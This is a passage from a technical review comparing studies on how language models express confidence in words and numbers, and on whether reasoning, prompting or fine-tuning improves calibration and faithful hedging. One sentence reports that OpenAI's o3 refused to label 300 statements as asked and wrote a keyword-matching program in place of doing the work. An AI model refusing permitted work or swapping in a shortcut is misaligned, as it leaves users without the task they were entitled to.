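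The evidence comes mainly from four comparisons published in 2025. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) compares six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* covers 80 models, including several with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth) varies how long one model can think, and *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues) varies the reasoning effort of another model.

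| Source | What varied | What the model had to do | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary or reasoning model | State confidence in its own answer | Better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* | Reasoning mode off or on | State confidence in its own answer | Better, mostly through higher accuracy |
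| Lacombe and colleagues | Length of reasoning | Predict how confident experts were | Slightly better, then worse |
| Renda and colleagues | Reasoning effort | Estimate a quantity and its uncertainty | Little change |

### Lower confidence without better answers

Yoon and colleagues told every model to reason about the question, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels. Each level paired a phrase with a probability range, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The models not trained to reason therefore also wrote a chain of thought, so the study compares two kinds of reasoning. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four from difficult multiple-choice exams.

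In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The results also held when the models gave only a phrase or only a number.

The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning rarely supplies a missing fact. The table covers three pairs of models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of factual questions that each have one clear answer. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second. Accuracy plus ECE is again the estimate of average confidence.

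| Models and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 85% → 77% | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Same pair, NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 81% → 69% | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 90% → 85% | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| Same pair, NonambigQA | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 89% → 78% | 0.643 → 0.721 |
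| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 85% → 79% | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Same pair, NonambigQA | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 81% → 74% | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so the lower calibration error must come from a drop in confidence of roughly 5 to 13 points. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose the 85% or 95% confidence level for more than four in five answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers over more levels. R1-Distill-Qwen still rarely went below 55%, and on NonambigQA all three reasoning models in the table remained overconfident by about 20 points or more.

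Six of the 36 comparisons behind the total of 33 are in doubt. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, two of the six reasoning models, have identical figures in all 16 columns of the results. Two different models are very unlikely to match like this by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. The pairs in the table above are unaffected, but the models in each pair were trained separately and may differ in more than how they reason.

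The three exceptions were all on multiple-choice questions, where an ordinary model had the higher AUROC. According to Yoon and colleagues, the answer options gave the ordinary models a hint. These models tended to state 95% confidence when their result was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest one.

### Taking the reasoning apart

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, gave the rest back to the model, and asked again for an answer and a confidence level. They used GPT-4.1 for the more delicate edits, such as removing phrases like "I think" and "maybe", or cutting every passage that didn't directly support the final answer.

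| What the model received | TriviaQA, ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| No reasoning about its confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Considering alternatives and changing direction mattered most, and without them the expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no reasoning. Reasoning explicitly about confidence contributed little. Ordinary step-by-step prompts may do so little for stated confidence because they tend to produce a direct argument for a single answer.

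One of the paper's examples shows how considering alternatives can help. The model's answer to a history question was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it rejected him.

However, the edit removed doubts along with detours. A model that reads a one-sided case for an answer has good reason to be more confident in it, so the result doesn't show that backtracking itself helps. The hedging phrases a model uses while reasoning can also change the number it gives afterwards. Without them, the model almost always chose 95% or 65% on TriviaQA, which made it more overconfident on average but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

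Yoon and colleagues also cut the models' reasoning off at each tenth of its length. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they reasoned for longer, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. But adding the word "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue past the point where it would have stopped did not reliably help.

Models not trained to reason can also state their confidence somewhat more accurately without further training. With three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 improved too, though their ECE fell by less. The prompt seems to need examples of doubtful, exploratory reasoning to have this effect.

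### Eighty models and one prompt

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tests models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. A single prompt asked each model to give a short step-by-step analysis, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure. To score the wording, the researchers deleted the confidence score and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the response sounded from 0 to 1.

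Averaged over all 80 models, the score for the wording beat the model's own number by roughly 10% on both calibration and AUROC. The researchers conclude that verbal confidence consistently does better, but the advantage comes largely from weaker models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, words | AUROC, number | AUROC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
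| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.1% | 0.498 | 0.397 | 0.525 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

According to the researchers, the smallest models had a high AUROC partly because the judge was detecting bad responses rather than expressions of doubt. These models often ignored the instructions or wrote no hedges. The judge gave such responses low scores, and many of them were also wrong.

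Even when responses are well written, the knowledge of the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, could influence its scores. Belem and colleagues found that models assign higher numbers to hedged statements they believe to be true, and Maverick answers 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The researchers checked how the judge interprets probability words and found that it gave stronger words higher numbers. But they used statements it could not verify, so the check couldn't show whether its knowledge affects its scores.

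The study's best evidence on reasoning comes from Qwen3, because the same model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. The prompt asked for a short analysis in both cases, so turning the reasoning mode on added a longer text to that analysis.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, number | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC, number | ECE, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 40% → 70% | 0.499 → 0.249 | 90% → 94% | 0.584 → 0.686 | 0.337 → 0.221 |
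| 8B | 59% → 84% | 0.320 → 0.073 | 91% → 91% | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.299 → 0.068 |
| 32B | 70% → 84% | 0.228 → 0.099 | 93% → 94% | 0.689 → 0.733 | 0.218 → 0.092 |
| 235B | 73% → 88% | 0.193 → 0.025 | 92% → 91% | 0.727 → 0.778 | 0.188 → 0.015 |

In these figures, the calibration error appears to have fallen because the models got more answers right, since their estimated average confidence hardly moved. The same happened with step-by-step prompts on mathematics problems. The rise in AUROC is better evidence for the researchers' claim that reasoning mode improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy.

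The accuracy figures also leave out some failures. The researchers dropped responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, 17% on average, and note that reasoning models often ran out of space before finishing. If this happened mainly on hard questions, dropping those responses would make reasoning mode look better than it was. For the 235B model in reasoning mode, the paper gives an accuracy of 67% in the text and 88% in the full results. Both could be correct if the lower figure counts unusable responses as wrong, but then about a quarter of the responses would have been unusable.

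Confidence was also more informative in the subjects the researchers classed as reasoning (mathematics, physics, biology and health) than in those they classed as knowledge (law, history, philosophy and psychology). The average AUROC was more than 10% higher in the reasoning subjects. This may be because a wrong calculation can leave visible signs, such as a result that matches none of the options, while a misremembered court ruling can look the same as a correct one. The grouping is rough, though, because biology and health also depend heavily on knowledge.

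### Predicting how confident climate scientists were

Lacombe and colleagues compared models' verbal judgements of confidence with human ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives statements in its reports labels such as "medium confidence", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. The researchers collected 8,094 labelled statements, hid the labels of 300 and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high".

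This is hard for people too. Three college-educated people without climate expertise chose the right label 36.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, reached 48.7%. GPT-4o and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, reached 44.0% and 45.0%. OpenAI's o3 at first refused to label all 300 statements at once, then wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The program got 40.7% right, so a statement's wording gives some clue to its label.

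For the test of reasoning length, Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens:

| Thinking budget | Accuracy | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 125 |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% | 135 |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% | 107 |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% | 125 |

The model's labels also exceeded the experts' labels by more on average, by 6% without reasoning and 21.3% with 384 tokens. A second test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% once the model reasoned, and was 62.2% with the largest budget.

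Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, but the climate results don't support so strong a claim. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and because the researchers tried many reasoning budgets, the best and worst will look more extreme than they are. At the maximum budget, the model was as accurate as it had been without reasoning. The budget test also covers only one model. Another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put its labels only 0.07 of a level too high on average, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o.

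"Overconfidence" also has a different meaning here, because the model judged how sure other people were of a statement and didn't say how sure it was of its own choice. A model that labelled a statement "high" instead of "medium" may have been very unsure which label was right. The experiment measured how well models reproduce an expert community's use of confidence terms, and long reasoning did not help them do so.

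Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model lacked information rather than reasoning ability. But IPCC reports print each label right after its statement, so the model could have found the labels by searching.

### Estimating real-world quantities

Renda and colleagues asked language models to estimate 178 quantities that the models are unlikely to have seen in print, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The quantities come from a health survey, a database of private companies and a set of job listings. The models had to give each estimate as a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, which shows their uncertainty without probability words.

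To measure calibration, the researchers split each distribution into four parts with a probability of 25% each. If $\hat{q}_j$ is the share of true values that fall into part $j$, the error is

$$\text{quartile ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|\hat{q}_j - 0.25\right|$$

If a model were well calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in each part. Too many fell in the lowest part, which means the models' estimates were usually too high. In the company data, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values. A calibrated bell curve would need only about 1.3.

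Reasoning models had the lowest calibration error on the job listings and the health survey but not on the company data. Most differences between model families were not significant. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had no meaningful effect on accuracy or calibration.

That result doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning itself. The lower settings reduced o4-mini's reasoning without removing it, and all the prompts in these tests asked for an explanation before the estimate. The test could also have missed a moderate effect, because with only 43 quantities from the job listings, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an error of about 0.2 by chance.

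### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it reasons or after it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these two figures should differ, because before reasoning the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has reached.

Suppose a model tries the same problem ten times and gets it right six times. The best confidence before reasoning is 60% on every attempt. This is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell the six good attempts from the four bad ones. Now suppose five of the attempts go smoothly and the other five run into contradictions. If four of the smooth ones and two of the others end in the right answer, the model should give 80% after a smooth attempt and 40% after a troubled one. Its AUROC for these ten attempts rises from 0.5 to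 0.71, but its average confidence is still 60%. In general,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer}) \,\big|\, \text{question}\bigr]$$

If a model's first estimate is well calibrated, its confidence should not rise on average as it reasons. Increases on some attempts should balance decreases on others.

Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both figures. During training, a model answers each question several times. Its reward is higher the closer its first figure is to the share of those answers that are right, and the closer its second figure is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best method that used a single confidence figure, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.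 Because the model was specially trained, this result doesn't show that an ordinary reasoning model distinguishes between the two estimates.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the experiment in which Yoon and colleagues shortened the model's reasoning. When they removed all of it, the model had to answer immediately and rate its confidence in that quick answer, rather than judge a reasoned answer or forecast what it could do with time to think.

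### Why the same few numbers keep coming back

Reasoning models can give any confidence from 0 to 100% but tend to repeat a few high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

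Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, might seem an obvious remedy. A common scheme gives the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that says 95% and is wrong loses 0.90, while one that says 40% and is wrong loses only 0.16. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model moved between a few favourite values without learning to give wrong answers lower ones.

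The reason is that this kind of training learns only from what the model actually says. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value $i$, $\eta_i$ is the internal score behind that probability, $u_i$ is the average reward for the value and $J$ is the average reward over all values. A model that chooses only between 95% and 40%, on questions where it is right 40% of the time, earns a higher average reward by saying 40%. But if it says 40% only once in a thousand responses, the push towards that value is about 160 times weaker than if it said 40% once in five.

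This explains why high values persist through training, but not how models came to prefer them. The trained model shows the effect. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They replaced the confidence stated in sample responses with the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question the model solves 60% of the time, a right answer gets 80% and a wrong one 30%. They also used the same number of examples for each value. This improved calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. The average blends the two kinds of confidence that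 Finlay and colleagues keep separate, and it is too cautious whenever the reasoning clearly shows that an answer is right or wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

The favourable results all concern a model's confidence in its own answers. Reasoning can produce evidence about whether an answer is correct, for instance when a second method gives a different result or the model generates another possible name. It is less likely to reveal how much evidence IPCC authors had for a statement, or what a survey found about people with diabetes, so a model can reason at length about such questions without finding any new information.

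The amount of reasoning also matters. Yoon and colleagues found large differences between ordinary and exploratory reasoning, but extending exploratory reasoning did not reliably help. This lack of reliable improvement agrees with the results for o4-mini, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash beyond its first few hundred tokens.

It is harder to explain why average confidence fell in Yoon and colleagues' study but not for Qwen3 in the 80-model comparison. The type of question may be one reason. Someone trying to recall a name may well think of several others, while an exam question seems settled once the reasoning reaches one of the listed options. Yoon and colleagues also made the models choose from ten confidence levels covering the whole scale, which may have drawn attention to the lower ones. Their figures for Qwen3 could have helped decide between these explanations, but those figures are in one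 of the two identical rows.

Model size probably matters too. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the advantage of reasoning models grew with size, and the smallest Qwen3 model's AUROC for numerical confidence was close to chance with reasoning mode both off (0.526) and on (0.519).

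## Do words and numbers about the same answer agree after reasoning?

When researchers ask a model about its confidence in different formats, the words and numbers agree poorly. No published study appears to have measured this agreement both with and without reasoning, so it's unclear whether reasoning would improve it. More evidence exists on faithful hedging, where a model's hedges match how much its answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. Examples of step-by-step reasoning improved this match slightly, while fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) improved it much more.

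The tests described so far don't show whether a model's words and numbers about the same answer agree. Round-trip error measures how consistently a model translates between words and numbers, but it doesn't involve an answer the model could be unsure about. The 80-model comparison collected hedges and numbers for the same answers, but it checked each against correctness rather than against the other.

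### Three ways to ask about confidence

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 3,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical. They asked the models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to decide whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and passing earned nothing.

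They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the questions are in the same order of confidence in both formats and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Before the experiment, they had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and decision to answer or pass | −0.069 |
| Label and decision to answer or pass | 0.247 |

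The low correlations for the number partly reflect how little it varied. In 13,121 of 15,000 cases, the models stated 90 or more, which leaves little to correlate with anything. But the decisions to pass show a real contradiction. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points, so it pays to answer whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. At 90%, answering earns 0.7 points on average. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

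Ghosh and colleagues varied the type of question but not the amount of reasoning. They also report a single correlation for each pair of formats, so we can't tell whether agreement was better on the mathematics problems. All five models are small and come from one family that is about two years old. One of them, a base model without instruction training, used only two of the five labels in nearly all cases. Larger models may be more consistent.

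The study also compared the labels with agreement among ten repeated answers, a measure that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. On 842 questions, agreement was about twice as informative about correctness as the labels. Researchers who study free hedging use this kind of agreement to measure the model's own uncertainty.

### How to score a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the usual measure of faithful hedging in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Suppose a model answers that a politician was "probably" born in 1961, and readers take "probably" to mean 70%. Researchers ask the same question 20 more times, and 12 of the new answers are compatible with 1961, so the model's confidence is 60%. The gap is 10 points, so the faithfulness is 0.90. If the model had written just "1961", which counts as 100% confidence,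 the gap would have been 40 points and the faithfulness 0.60. The measure also penalizes unnecessary hedging, so if all 20 answers had agreed with 1961, the plain answer would have scored 1 and "probably" only 0.70.

For a response with several claims, the formula averages the gaps:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}_i - \text{conf}_i\bigr|$$

Here $\text{dec}_i$ is how certain claim $i$ sounds, as judged by another language model, and $\text{conf}_i$ is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. To score a model on a set of questions, the researchers sort its answers into ten groups by confidence and give each group equal weight. Otherwise, a model that was nearly always confident could score well without ever hedging.

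With a plain prompt, five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they hardly ever hedged. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure people and works. No other score with that instruction was above 0.59. Adding examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's score but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

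Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score of a model that ignores its own uncertainty, whether it always sounds certain or chooses its tone at random. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, but a model can ignore its uncertainty and still do much better. If all its answers have the same decisiveness $d$ and its confidence covers the scale evenly, the score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

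A model that sounded 70% sure of everything would score 0.71, and one that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75. Even a model that chose how sure to sound at random, with every level equally likely, would score about 0.67. So a higher score can mean that a model's hedges fit its uncertainty better, or only that it hedges more. Yona and colleagues also compared decisiveness with confidence directly and found only a weak correlation in two of their best-scoring combinations of model and prompt.

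### Reasoning prompts and free hedging

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each set.

They also tested more elaborate prompts on five of the models, using three sets of mostly factual questions. All of these prompts included a basic instruction to hedge when uncertain. Some added four example questions with suitably hedged answers, and the chain-of-thought version of these examples also described how to think through the uncertainty.

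| Model | Basic instruction | With examples | Examples with reasoning | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The cleanest comparison is between examples with and without reasoning. Adding reasoning raised the score for all five models, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for four of them. Without any examples, the step-by-step instructions averaged 0.63, as did a prompt that didn't ask for steps but told the model it had a perfect sense of its own certainty. Liu and colleagues tried several wordings of each of these two prompts and kept the one with the best average score, which may exaggerate the gains a little.

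The average score rose from 0.58 with the basic instruction to 0.64 when the examples included reasoning. This doesn't show that the hedges fitted the uncertainty better, because a model that sounded equally sure of every answer would show the same rise if its expressed confidence fell from 91% to 83%. The test also left out mathematics problems, where step-by-step prompts have had their largest effects, and limited responses to 250 tokens, which left little room for exploring alternatives.

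In MetaFaith, the researchers' own method, a strong language model writes the instructions. The table shows results on PopQA for prompts written by GPT-4o. The prompts in every column but the first add something to the basic instruction. "Reflection" prompts make the model consider its confidence before answering, and "self-knowledge" prompts tell it that it's good at judging its confidence. The lists of hedges draw on the University of Illinois survey.

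| Model | Basic instruction | List of hedges | Reflection | Self-knowledge | Self-knowledge and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These gains are much larger than those from reasoning in the examples. However, reflection was no better on average than telling the model that it knew its own confidence. The list of hedges alone produced about 70% of the gain from the full prompt, which suggests that the models benefited mainly from being reminded of the available words, although the other additions helped too. A model could score 0.75 by sounding 50% sure of everything, and none of the scores exceeds that. To interpret these scores, we would again need to know how the hedges varied with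 confidence.

### Some scores are too low to be right

One reasoning prompt, Fact-and-Reflection, seemed to lower scores sharply. It has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.17 to 0.29 with this method, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the basic instruction, and conclude that it harms faithful hedging.

But bad hedging can't explain all of these scores. An answer with 50% confidence can't be more than 50 points from any tone, so even a model that always chose the worst possible tone would score about 0.25. If all ten confidence groups contain answers, the score can't drop below 0.20, but seven of the 16 Fact-and-Reflection scores are lower than that. Some groups were probably empty and counted as zero. If so, the low scores show that the confidence estimates covered only part of the scale, and they are weak evidence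 of whether reflection harms hedging.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of words with numbers. Liu and colleagues checked how well a model's hedges matched the confidence it stated as a number, instead of the confidence measured from repeated answers. With the basic instruction, four models scored between 0.15 and 0.36 when they stated one number, and between 0.43 and 0.52 when they gave four guesses with a number for each. The researchers infer that the words and numbers agree poorly. But a model that consistently sounded certain and stated 95% would also score below 0.10 if the nine empty groups counted as zero, even though its words and numbers agreed.

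Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning more directly in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, first with minimal reasoning and then with its default setting, which added about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. They report that reasoning substantially improved the model's hedging, with or without an instruction to hedge. However, they judged the hedges against whether the answers were correct, so some of the improvement may come from more correct answers, as it did for stated numbers. They did not check whether GPT-5's hedges moved closer to its own numerical confidence.

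### When nobody asks for a hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked only for accurate and concise answers and, like most users, didn't tell the models to hedge. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56).

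Each question also had a version without a crucial detail. For example, the question of which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of these cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

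The 75.3% figure depends on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements, so an answer containing "likely" could count as unhedged. Their two raters agreed only moderately at first and had to score the wording again. An unhedged wrong answer can also be faithful in Yona and colleagues' sense if the model would give the same wrong answer every time.

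The study used the lowest reasoning setting for three of the models and turned thinking off for the two Gemma models, so it shows how the models hedge with little or no reasoning. It didn't test whether more reasoning would help.

### Telling a model to hedge

Tao and colleagues tested the simplest alternative to a reasoning prompt, which is to tell the model to hedge if it is uncertain. The table shows SimpleQA results averaged over ten models and for four of them individually. The hedge columns show the plain prompt first and the hedging instruction second.

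| Model | ECE, hedges | AUROC, hedges | ECE, number | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

A one-sentence instruction made hedges about as informative as numbers on average, though it hardly helped GPT-5. The two formats still differed greatly within some models. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well, while its numbers did no better than chance, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The hedges and numbers came from separate prompts, so these differences may partly reflect the prompts. The AUROC also treats a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model can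 improve its score by refusing more often.

Tao and colleagues trained a small model to turn hedges into numbers, using human ratings. Its scores typically differed from the average human rating by about 7 points. GPT-5's scores differed by about 17 points with the scoring method of Yona and colleagues and about 14 with a simpler prompt. A better scorer gives researchers a more accurate picture of how readers would interpret what a chatbot writes.

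However, Tao and colleagues made the scorer's task easier by removing most of the disagreement between people. They collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences and kept only those close to the average for the level of confidence each sentence was supposed to express, which left 12,762 ratings and 1,622 sentences. They note that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", but an average can't represent both.

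### Training a model to hedge

Fine-tuning could make models hedge appropriately without a special prompt. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B each of 200 questions ten times, measured how much the answers varied, and trained the model on sentences with a matching level of confidence. On other questions from SimpleQA, the trained model did worse than the original model with a hedging instruction (AUROC 0.58 versus 0.66). On NQ-Open, a set of easier questions that people had typed into a search engine, the trained model did much better than the original with the instruction (AUROC 0.73 versus 0.57, ECE 0.28 versus 0.41).

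Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tied the phrases more closely to human usage. They sampled ten answers to each training question and added a phrase, either within the sentence or at the end, based on how consistent the answers were. For instance, an answer with 55 to 70% confidence got "likely", and one with 20 to 30% got "unlikely". These ranges come from a review of studies on how people translate probability words into numbers. The table gives the faithfulness scores on PopQA.

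| Model | Plain prompt | Hedging instruction | Trained, phrase in the sentence | Trained, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 13B did nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77), and its accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points compared with the plain prompt.

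This model used the whole range of phrases and scored 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 for sounding 50% sure of everything. If it had attached the same phrases to its answers at random, the formula would give only about 0.63, based on the phrase frequencies Eikema and colleagues report. So most of the improvement must come from choosing the right phrase for each answer. The available results for reasoning prompts and MetaFaith don't establish this for those methods.

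The evaluation favoured the trained models in one respect, because Eikema and colleagues judged how certain each answer sounded using the same table of phrases they had used in training. When they trained a model on different phrases, it scored 0.80, but they also changed the judge's examples to match those phrases.

The trained models' language is also not very human. In the version that puts the uncertainty phrase inside the answer sentence, OLMo 2 13B called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. For example, one sampled answer says it is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. The phrase is meant to indicate that the model rarely gives this answer when asked again, but a reader would probably take the sentence as a denial. A person with so little confidence would be more likely to say "I don't know" or "my best guess is Roger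 Michell".

Eikema and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 13B to give its confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, slightly better than with words. They trained both versions to match the variation in repeated answers, so the words and numbers should agree better than an untrained model's, but they did not compare the two directly.

No study compares reasoning prompts, MetaFaith and fine-tuning on the same test. Eikema and colleagues write that their method appears to bring larger gains than MetaFaith, but they did not run MetaFaith. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. With a plain prompt on PopQA, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.32 in the tests by Liu and colleagues and 0.52 in those by Eikema and colleagues. This 0.20 difference is as large as the advantage of fine-tuning over the hedging instruction for the same model. The results of Tao and colleagues are even harder to compare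 because they measure whether hedges match correctness.

### What readers take from the wording

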